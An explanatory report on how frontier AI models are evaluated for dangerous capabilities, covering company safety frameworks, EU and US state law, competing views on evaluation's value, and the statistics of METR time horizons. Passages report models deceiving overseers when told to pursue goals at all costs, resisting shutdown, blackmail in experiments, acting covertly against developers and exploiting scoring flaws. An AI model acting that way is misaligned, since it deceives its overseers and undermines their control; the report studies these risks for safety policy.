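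When a model scores above the indicative threshold, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results along with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for more research. It then makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The company may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change publicly, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

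OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model has crossed a threshold when the company could not tell whether it had. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with the law, describes this as a precaution rather than a fixed duty. It also notes that on some tests a low score helps rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model would succeed outside the test.

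In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. By then the company had decided that the framework needed to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the new approach would cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning,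 the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company was still working on the rules for this.

OpenAI's account of who now does its testing is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind and the other companies

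Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April, calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. The April version added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some of these risks and for models that might act covertly against their developers' wishes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

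Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with "alert thresholds". It sets these thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for safety. For AI research, the company may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into using the models for AI research than it does, whereas a determined attacker might put far more effort into a cyberattack than its testers would.

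If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff investigate and prepare a response, usually stronger safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the people responding to an alert change the threshold that triggered it.

Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if its internal governance bodies judge the remaining risk acceptable. They may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections. The requirement for safeguards against misuse applies to external release but not to internal use. For models that reach a critical level for AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. Security for the weights is a separate condition, which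 the company can meet by reaching the recommended level or by judging its present security adequate. Google DeepMind can therefore withhold a model from customers because of a test result, but a result in either category does not oblige it to stop developing the model.

Other companies' promises vary too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies. Eight contain conditions for halting development, nine cover how often to evaluate, and only seven cover elicitation. A policy that doesn't cover elicitation can require a company to test its models but still allow it to report low scores that result from a poor attempt to draw out their capabilities.

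### The European Union

European law imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. By default, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

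Signatories must test for four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define risk levels in advance and try to elicit as much capability from a model as a realistic attacker could. In most cases they also bring in independent outside evaluators. Before putting a model on the market, they send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. They also agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

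The company decides by its own criteria whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the Commission can challenge that decision. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An evaluation result could therefore lead the Commission to order a model off the European market, but only after an argument about whether the risk is acceptable, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a score that decides this.

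OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts this into practice with three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The upper two biology tiers use almost the same words as High and Critical. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, however, because the study of that risk is so new. It also thinks that monitoring use after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

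### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and use the assessments when deciding on release. The law does not prescribe any test, threshold or pass mark. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

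Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This could make voluntary promises enforceable, but companies choose which promises to put in the framework that the law covers. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) also has one, the Frontier Governance Framework, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. A company can also revise the framework that the law covers if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

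The separation has one advantage for the public, since the legal document has to cover smaller disasters. OpenAI's legal definition includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its voluntary framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $1 million penalty is modest, however, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that the main rules cover.

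New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law.

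Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two, except that it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can catch a company that skips tests it promised to run or misreports the results. How far the auditors may question a company's methods determines whether they can also catch tests that were too weak.

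Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared three bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let a federal official block the release of dangerous models, a power that the three state laws do not give to anyone. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

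### The British and American institutes

Both national institutes got new names and narrower purposes in 2025. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers set it up without the power to demand a model, so it tests by agreement with developers. It advises the government on what it finds.

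In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to make voluntary agreements with companies and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples. It also told the center to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to resist what the department regards as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, though these tasks have little to do with preventing accidents. If the center finds a model dangerous, it can tell the company but has no power to stop the release.

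The British institute now sees risks during model development as well as at release. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear during the training and evaluation of frontier models. OpenAI's proposal for documentation before training runs, published two weeks earlier, rests on a similar concern. A model that can break into computers may do so from inside its developer's own test environment, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Existing rules mostly focus on release. The European Code covers development, and California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but the American state laws do not require a model to pass a test before training continues.

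### How much legal force each demand has

The table sorts these rules by what a developer has to do, from least to most demanding. The European entries combine the AI Act with the Code that most leading developers have signed.

| Demand on the developer | Backed by law | Promised by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | All twelve companies with frameworks |
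| Run tests | European Union; California, as far as the developer's own legal framework commits it | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each by its own methods |
| Report results | European Union, to the AI Office; California, in a public summary | Anthropic in Risk Reports; OpenAI in public summaries for major releases |
| Submit to audit | Illinois from 2028; European Union, through outside evaluation with some exceptions | Anthropic, through a yearly check of its procedures and outside review of some Risk Reports |
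| Withhold a model | European Union, if the risk is unacceptable; California, if the developer's own legal framework requires it | OpenAI until safeguards are sufficient; Google DeepMind for outside release; Anthropic in two competitive situations |

The legal requirements get weaker towards the bottom of the table, where they would matter most in an emergency. In California, a developer that publishes nothing clearly breaks the law, but one that releases a dangerous model after publishing an honest summary of its tests may not, unless its own framework ruled out the release. European regulators have more power, but they would have to show that a company's judgement of acceptable risk was wrong, probably using the company's own test results.

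## Three views of how much evaluation contributes

Most of these laws and company policies treat evaluation results as evidence to act on. People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether that is wise. Some see testing as the foundation for other safety measures. Others find it useful but think companies and governments rely on it for answers it can't give, and still others think it has made a catastrophe more likely. All three groups take the danger seriously but disagree about what tests can establish and how institutions respond to the results.

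### Evaluation as a foundation

Barnes set out the case for evaluation in her 2023 talk, to an audience already worried about existential risk, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. She asked them to suppose that somebody had built an AI system that posed such a risk, and to consider how that could have happened. Her argument goes like this:

1. People who build or deploy such a system probably won't intend a catastrophe. Either they will wrongly think the system is safe, or they will know it is risky and go ahead because they expect somebody else to do something dangerous anyway.
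2. Tests that can tell whether a system is dangerous would stop people from wrongly thinking it safe.
3. If the tests are concrete enough, companies can agree in advance which precautions a given result requires. A company has less reason to rush when its competitors have made the same agreement.
4. Evaluators can build such tests if, for each new generation of models, they work out how it might cause a catastrophe and which abilities it would need.
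5. If a few willing companies adopt a good standard early, governments can later make it compulsory.

Therefore, building good evaluations would substantially reduce both the mistakes and the competitive pressure that could lead to catastrophe.

Barnes hoped only that the plan would provide about an extra year, at a point when models were very capable, for alignment researchers to study those models or use them for research. She did not expect to hold back dangerous systems indefinitely, and she said she wasn't sure exactly how evaluation would have its effect.

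She thought companies would agree because any reasonable person would accept a promise that applied only when a system really might kill everyone. In her view, they hesitated mainly because measurements were poor and auditors were hard to trust, so better tests would make agreement easier. She worried about subjectivity, because evaluators have to judge whether a model finished a task and how much help to give it, and no company wants its release to depend on whether the auditor likes it. She proposed writing down the procedure in as much detail as possible and accepting that some trust would still be necessary. Cost didn't worry her, since a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can spend a few percent of that on checking the result.

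The argument works if the tests are good enough, but some of its steps require much better tests than others. A test that catches half of all dangerous systems gives useful warning about those, but it also passes the rest, which may encourage people to think the rest are safe. To prevent the mistake Barnes described, a test would have to catch nearly every dangerous system.

Even a perfect test would not remove the competitive pressure. A company that knows its model is dangerous, and expects a competitor to release a similar one next month, still has a reason to release first. Only the agreement relieves that pressure, and only if every serious competitor joins and can check that the others comply. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a post on the game theory of testing, argues more generally that evaluation is much less useful alone than combined with commitments, penalties and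 reputations. Anthropic's experience fits this, since in 2026 it gave up most of its promises to stop even if others did not, on the ground that its competitors might carry on.

Barnes's starting point also leaves out people who do intend harm. Someone who steals a model's weights is not acting on a mistaken belief that a test could correct, and has not signed any agreement. In that case, testing helps only by showing the developer how carefully to guard the weights.

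Governments have partly fulfilled the hope that they would make early standards compulsory. California now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that a few companies adopted voluntarily in 2023. Under the European Code of Practice, developers draw up such a framework and give it to the AI Office, but they do not have to publish it in full. But Barnes's argument depends on the red lines in those frameworks, and governments have mostly let companies set these themselves.

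### Useful, but carrying too much weight

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examined how much of this evaluators could deliver. They wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They want developers to continue testing and to do it better, and they object only to the weight that policy places on the results:

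1. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it. A model that fails might still succeed with better tools, more training or a more skilful user, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything.
2. Tests of present models do not reliably show what future models will be able to do.
3. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, and nobody knows how to measure reliably what it would choose to do with them.
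4. Evaluators can test only for dangers that they have thought of.
5. A policy that waits for a worrying result may therefore wait too long.

Therefore, evaluation should be neither the only trigger for precautions nor the main determinant of policy.

Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about tests for misuse than about tests for AI systems acting on their own. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. A well-equipped team can use a version that doesn't refuse and train it further, so if the team gets nowhere, an amateur using the public product probably will too. That advantage disappears if the weights leak. It may not exist against a state, and outsiders can't easily tell because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart think tests for misuse could work in principle, though they considered it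 extremely likely that the tests of 2024 were missing important threats or abilities.

If a system is misaligned, evaluators would have to be as good at eliciting its abilities as the system is at using them; being better than human attackers would not be enough. Late discovery is also more dangerous. A developer that finds after training that its model could help a terrorist can still decline to release it, but a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do damage during training or while the company's staff use it.

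The doubt about forecasting applies to a central part of company frameworks. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear some way before the dangerous ones, and hope to install safeguards in the interval. The interval can be too short for this to work. In an invented example, a developer tests each time its training effort quadruples, at 8 units and then at 32. If the precursor appears at 10 units and the dangerous ability at 30, the developer finds both for the first time in the second test. Under the sixfold buffer that Anthropic has since dropped, the dangerous ability would have been placed at 60 units or later. A single breakthrough in training or elicitation may also produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, leaving no interval at all.

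In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have considered every important threat, that the proxy tasks resemble real ones and that elicitation was adequate. A developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to halt development. The later paper adds audits by outsiders who have the same access to the model as the developer, better security, and monitoring for signs of misalignment. It also recommends "conservative red lines", set well short of real danger, at which a developer stops until it can make a principled case for continuing. The two researchers admit that they have no adequate answer to how to make AI systems safe.

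Few people dispute the limits the two researchers describe. OpenAI's own framework treats a test result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. It is harder to justify the researchers' conclusion about policy from these limits, because people in every field act on tests that cannot prove the absence of a fault. An airliner can pass its inspections and still crash, but regulators rely on them because a long record shows how rarely that happens. AI has no such record, which supports the researchers' position, but a policymaker also needs to know whether anything else would work better than testing.

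Barnett and Thiergart's own proposal still depends on evaluations, since a developer would use them to learn that its model had reached a red line. This is consistent as long as evaluation results can stop development but can't by themselves permit it to continue. To continue, a developer would need a principled safety case, which they do not believe anyone can yet make for a powerful autonomous system. Applied strictly, their position would halt frontier development once models reached the red lines, which is close to what some of evaluation's harshest critics want.

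### When alarming results change nothing

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, also supports policy based on evaluation, because he thinks safety rules would be blunt and easy to attack without it. He was writing when OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was new. His concern is political, and it would remain even if the tests were technically excellent:

1. Evaluation can influence policy only if it keeps its political support.
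2. Journalists, company founders and AI developers reward dramatic findings.
3. People who are worried about AI and people who are not can each read the same finding as proof that they were right.
4. Companies release models in spite of alarming findings, and no visible disaster follows.
5. Each such release makes the next alarm easier to dismiss.

Therefore, more evaluation without consequences could leave evaluators with less influence when a danger is real.

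Developers gain from alarming results because a report that a model can scheme or help hackers also advertises its capabilities. They decide who gets early access and which findings to feature at release. The press doesn't correct for this because, according to Leicht, a headline about a model misbehaving in 1% of trials is almost as good as one about a model misbehaving in half of them.

Leicht calls the problem of conflicting interpretations the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that looks like either animal. Suppose a model deceives its overseers after evaluators instruct it to pursue a goal at all costs. Safety advocates see a model capable of deception, while sceptics see a model that followed its prompt. Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple. The ability to deceive may come with ordinary progress and matter little by itself, but users also give models strange prompts,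 and a single bad prompt shouldn't be enough to make a widely available model scheme. If a legislator wanted to ban the release of models above some level of scheming, the two sides wouldn't agree on whether a model had reached it. Leicht recommends putting more emphasis on what models tend to do, and on how much harm their help with something like a cyberattack would actually cause.

Leicht argued that if evaluations show present models to be seriously dangerous, releasing them is a scandal, and evaluators should say so publicly and call for a halt. If the results show only where the technology is heading, presenting them dramatically is misleading, and sceptics will remember it. He believed the second case applied to the models of the time. He wanted each evaluation to state whether its finding concerned the present model or the general trend, and to lead to a recommendation, which could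 range from not releasing the model at all to releasing it without limits.

The dilemma leaves out small probabilities of very large harms. Suppose an alarming result means that releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. That risk is far too high to accept casually, but if companies released 100 such models, there would be about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that no catastrophe occurred. If none did, most people would conclude that the evaluators had been wrong 100 times. A warning can also look mistaken if the company responded with safeguards that prevented the harm. Leicht may therefore be right about how the public would react even when the alarms were justified. His proposed recommendations would help, since evaluators could say in advance that they expected a low probability of a very bad outcome.

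Barnes had predicted nearly the opposite reaction. She expected sceptics to find it harder to argue with safety researchers as the risks became more concrete, and she wanted standards ready by then. Neither she nor Leicht had much evidence about how officials respond to a long series of alarming results. One participant in a later online discussion, *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, asserts that evaluations do not convince policymakers at all. Another agrees that evaluations have become less useful for governance but still values them for safety cases, because they can show the upper limit of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can show this.

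Leicht also warns that some of the same funders pay for both evaluation organisations and nominally independent policy groups that want governments to require evaluation. Opponents can portray this as one part of a movement creating business for another. He also points to a conflict of interest involving Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support. He proposes that evaluators become ordinary commercial contractors, while AI safety institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide which tests to order.

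### Evaluation as harm

An adviser to ControlAI, an organisation that warns lawmakers about the risk of extinction from AI, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that such repairs are not enough. The essay, which appeared on the online forum LessWrong in 2026, concerns outside evaluators and names METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming. Put as steps, the argument is this:

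1. Evaluation reduces the danger only if companies have to stop or change course after a bad result.
2. No regulation requires independent tests or action on what they find.
3. Evaluators take money, skilled people and attention away from efforts to pass such regulation.
4. When leading experts warn that a technology could cause human extinction, and agree on little else about it, companies should have to prove that their work will not do so before they continue.
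5. Evaluation reverses this, because it lets companies continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.
6. Evaluators depend on the companies for access and share staff with them, so their claim to independence gives the public false reassurance.

Therefore, evaluation is harmful and should receive no further investment. The adviser considers it plausible that the work should stop altogether.

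Much of the evidence comes from the evaluators' own documents. Apollo Research published an account of how its work could reduce risk. The first two assumptions in that account were that regulations would require external audits and would require action after worrying results. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist. The AI Security Institute has written that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", and the adviser asks why companies should then be free to continue unless a tester objects.

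The adviser also knew of no model that anyone had blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. But the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, identified one case of binding government action among 211 findings of possible hazards.

The adviser also complains that evaluators are reluctant to mention extinction. The adviser searched three websites for the word and found it nowhere on the AI Security Institute's, twice on METR's and once on Apollo's. In the adviser's experience, people take this silence as neutral confirmation that the situation is not urgent. The count is weak evidence, since METR's mission statement, which the essay quotes, refers to determining whether a system carries "significant risk of a global catastrophe".

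If missing laws were the only problem, evaluation would be useless but not harmful. To show that it is harmful, a critic must show that evaluators displaced better work, shifted the burden of proof or misled people. The adviser claims that they displaced better work but doesn't show what the same people and funders would have done otherwise.

A company can change its plans voluntarily after a test, and officials can use the findings to argue for new rules, so the claim that tests matter only when a law compels action is also too strong. ControlAI has sometimes cited evaluators' studies, though the adviser says it now prefers the research group Palisade's report on models resisting shutdown and Anthropic's experiments on blackmail. Both are also tests of how models behave, so the objection is mainly to organisations that test models in partnership with their developers and say little about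 extinction.

One reader thought the essay overstated its case but offered another argument for it. Evaluators regard their work as cooperative because they only report facts. But an official who knows little about AI may relax on hearing that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, and later regret not having acted sooner. The reader concluded that sharing mainly the information that makes people take the problem seriously could be more cooperative, but warned that this was not a solid basis for decisions. That warning is justified because an evaluator known to withhold reassuring results would have little credibility when it reported an alarming one.

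### Do working methods have to come before regulation?

Other readers of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objected that regulations do exist, listing the European AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a Texas law and a South Korean one. They also noted that the European Code of Practice calls for external evaluation. This disproves the adviser's claim as written, at least about independent tests. The claim about required action is better supported, since no law specifies a test result that would stop a release.

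Some readers thought evaluators had helped make even these laws possible. One called regulation a "chicken-egg problem", because legislators struggle to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details of applying it. They could create an agency with broad powers, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and let it develop the details later. But this takes more political will, and the agency might stall and achieve nothing. Another said legislators find it convenient when a means of enforcement already exists. If evaluators are already testing models by agreement, a law only has to make the testing compulsory.

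This is the same mechanism as in the last step of Barnes's argument. It gives a good reason to develop tests before a law passes, but it doesn't show that the tests must come first. A legislature doesn't need a reliable test of dangerous capability to protect employees who report dangers, limit the computing power used in training, or require a company to disclose what it has tested. Disclosure rules would also help produce the evidence that later rules need. The reply also works only if someone eventually passes the stronger law. Until then, a government reluctant to act can always say that the methods are not ready.

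One reader defended evaluation by citing the history of American drug regulation, which supports both sides. Companies could once sell whatever medicines they liked, and regulation grew in stages. A 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe before it was sold, and a 1962 law added proof that it was effective. As the reader said, earlier rules laid the groundwork for later ones, and evaluators hope to do the same for AI. But many drugs on the market in 1962 had never been through a controlled trial, and manufacturers ran trials afterwards because the law required them to. Both laws also followed public outrage over a disaster, the first over a poisonous medicine in 1937 and the second over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Evaluators are trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe, so they can't rely on one to create the political will for regulation.

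Some evaluators still doubt that the methods are ready. After incidents of misbehaviour by AI systems led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some of their training, many people proposed that outside evaluators verify the companies' promises and audit their safety policies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) drew on her work at METR, though she was speaking for herself. She worried that these proposals put "the cart before the horse", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or disprove.

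Cotra wants evaluators to act more like scientists, who form hypotheses, test them creatively, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety measures that work, and readers could judge whether the evaluators had done competent work. Outside researchers could also help set the standards, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from fast progress. Cotra still expects the industry to need standards that apply to every company, including internationally, and thinks companies should slow down by themselves where necessary in the meantime.

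More than three years after Barnes's talk, Cotra judged that the field still lacked the shared understanding needed even to discuss standards for loss of control. In October 2026, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California and dozens of countries already wanted mandatory audits of AI, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. This is a problem for the view that methods must precede regulation, because officials may now give tests legal weight that some of the testers do not think the tests justify.

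### Who has to prove what

The adviser and the readers who replied were partly talking about different burdens of proof. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, the adviser says companies should have to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that their research will not kill everyone. One reader answered that in common-law countries an activity is legal until the legislature restricts it, so the public must make the case for a law. Both can be right, because the public may have to persuade legislators to pass a law, and that law may then require companies to prove their products are safe, as drug law does.

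AI companies could already release models without proving they were safe before METR or the AI Security Institute existed, so evaluators did not create that situation either. Evaluators moved the burden of proof onto the public only if governments were otherwise about to place it on the companies. People who were active in 2023 still disagree about whether that was possible.

Testing by itself also doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof. A government could allow every release unless a test reveals a danger, or forbid every release until the developer has shown that its model is safe, and evaluators might run the same tests under either rule. *Declare and Justify* proposes the second approach, because a developer would have to halt if it could not justify the assumptions behind its results. Most company frameworks, which add safeguards at capability thresholds, are closer to the first.

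Whether a test reduces the risk or adds to it can depend on what companies would do without the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models could cause a catastrophe, that a test identifies 80 of those 100, and that a set of precautions prevents the catastrophe in nine cases out of ten. If companies would otherwise release every model without precautions, there are 100 potential catastrophes. If they test every model and apply the precautions to those the test identifies as dangerous, the number falls to 28, with 20 from dangerous models that the test missed and 8 from models for which the precautions didn't work.

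Now suppose that companies would otherwise apply the precautions to every model. Without testing, there would be 10 potential catastrophes. If the companies introduce the test and drop the precautions for models that pass, the number rises to 28. Barnes's argument assumes something like the first situation, while the adviser compares evaluation with something like the second, or with an outright ban. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, companies add precautions after a bad result but never remove them after a good one. This would prevent the increase, but companies would also have to keep the precautions for 900 harmless models.

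Much of the adviser's case therefore depends on how cautious companies should have to be before anyone has tested anything. The adviser's standard, proof beyond doubt that frontier AI research is safe, amounts to a ban on that research because nobody can now meet it. The adviser does want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Somebody who accepts the standard will reject today's company policies and laws however good the tests are. Better tests would also not settle the political question of whether a pause is likely. The reader who defended evaluation with the example of drug regulation was "deeply sympathetic" to a pause but thought one unlikely, and preferred to prepare for a strong regulator.

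### Where the views divide on the facts

How much risk society should accept is a question of values. The three views also depend on five questions of fact:

1. Can a test show that a model lacks a dangerous capability? Barnes's plan depends on it, at least until developers have other grounds for calling a model safe. Barnett and Thiergart say that tests cannot do this, except perhaps for misuse by attackers less capable than the evaluators.
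2. Do test scores predict real-world harm? Evaluators rely on proxy tasks, and Leicht fears that dramatic results will discredit later warnings.
3. Have evaluation results changed what developers and governments did? Those who defend evaluation expect companies and officials to act on bad results. Its critics think they mostly carry on as before.
4. How independent are the evaluators? If companies can influence what outside testers examine or publish, the public may get reassurance that it should not trust.
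5. Does evaluation speed up AI, cause accidents or displace other safety work? An accurate and influential test could still do more harm than good if the effort to build it helped developers make models more capable, caused damage outside the laboratory, or used up money and people that would have achieved more elsewhere.

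## Can a test show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model is weak enough, as the GPT-4 agents of 2023 were. This is harder to show once a model passes most of the easy tasks and its developer has to rely on the few it still fails. Leading models reached that stage in software engineering and AI research in early 2026.

### What sixty failures prove

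If a model breaks into a practice network once, it has the ability to do so, even if it fails later. Each real success therefore puts a lower bound on what the model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR searches its results for signs that a model exploited a flaw in the scoring, then has several people review the suspicious cases.

A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed on that attempt, with those tools and instructions. Many failures in a row put an upper bound on its chance of success, but a looser one than most people would guess. Suppose a model tries to break into a network 60 times and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that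 the model succeeds on less than about 5% of attempts.

An attacker can try more than once, and at 4.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Evaluators could therefore see the same 60 failures from a model that can never break in and from one that would almost certainly succeed if an attacker tried 100 times. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 1%, they would have to lower the bound to about one in 10,000 per attempt. That takes roughly 30,000 attempts without a success, and one attempt at a long task can run for hours.

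Real attempts aren't independent, which makes the bound looser still. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeats therefore add less information than their number suggests. If the 60 failures came from six attempts at each of ten tasks, and all six attempts at a task always ended the same way, the evaluators would effectively have only ten observations, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 5%.

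Dependence also limits what an attacker gains by retrying. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task it had always failed would probably not have helped. But an attacker with many possible targets can move on to another.

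### How much a better set-up can add

These bounds apply only to the elicitation the evaluators used. If someone later finds better prompts or tools, the 60 failures don't show how likely the model is to succeed with them.

The gains can be much larger than the 30% that Google DeepMind's testers got from a few weeks' work. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They estimated how much more computing power the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that rules out a capability by a narrow margin is therefore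 assuming that nobody will do this fairly cheap work better than its own staff did.

METR found smaller differences when it changed its testing software in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* compares results for the same models on the old system, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect. METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. On the original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3 scored 94 and 78. Both models had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria. On METR's larger set of tasks, however, the gap nearly disappeared, and o3 scored 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. Competent evaluators may therefore get similar results from different software, but comparing two known set-ups can't show how much better a model would do with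 an untried one.

### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon because a benchmark score has no clear meaning outside the benchmark. A time horizon can be compared with something familiar, such as a morning's work.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that times of two hours and eight hours count as four. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable human times and relies on an expert's value instead. It then runs each model on every task six times and records whether each attempt succeeded. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

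*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The curve depends on the logarithm of *t*, so doubling a task's length has the same effect on the odds whether the task takes two minutes or ten hours.

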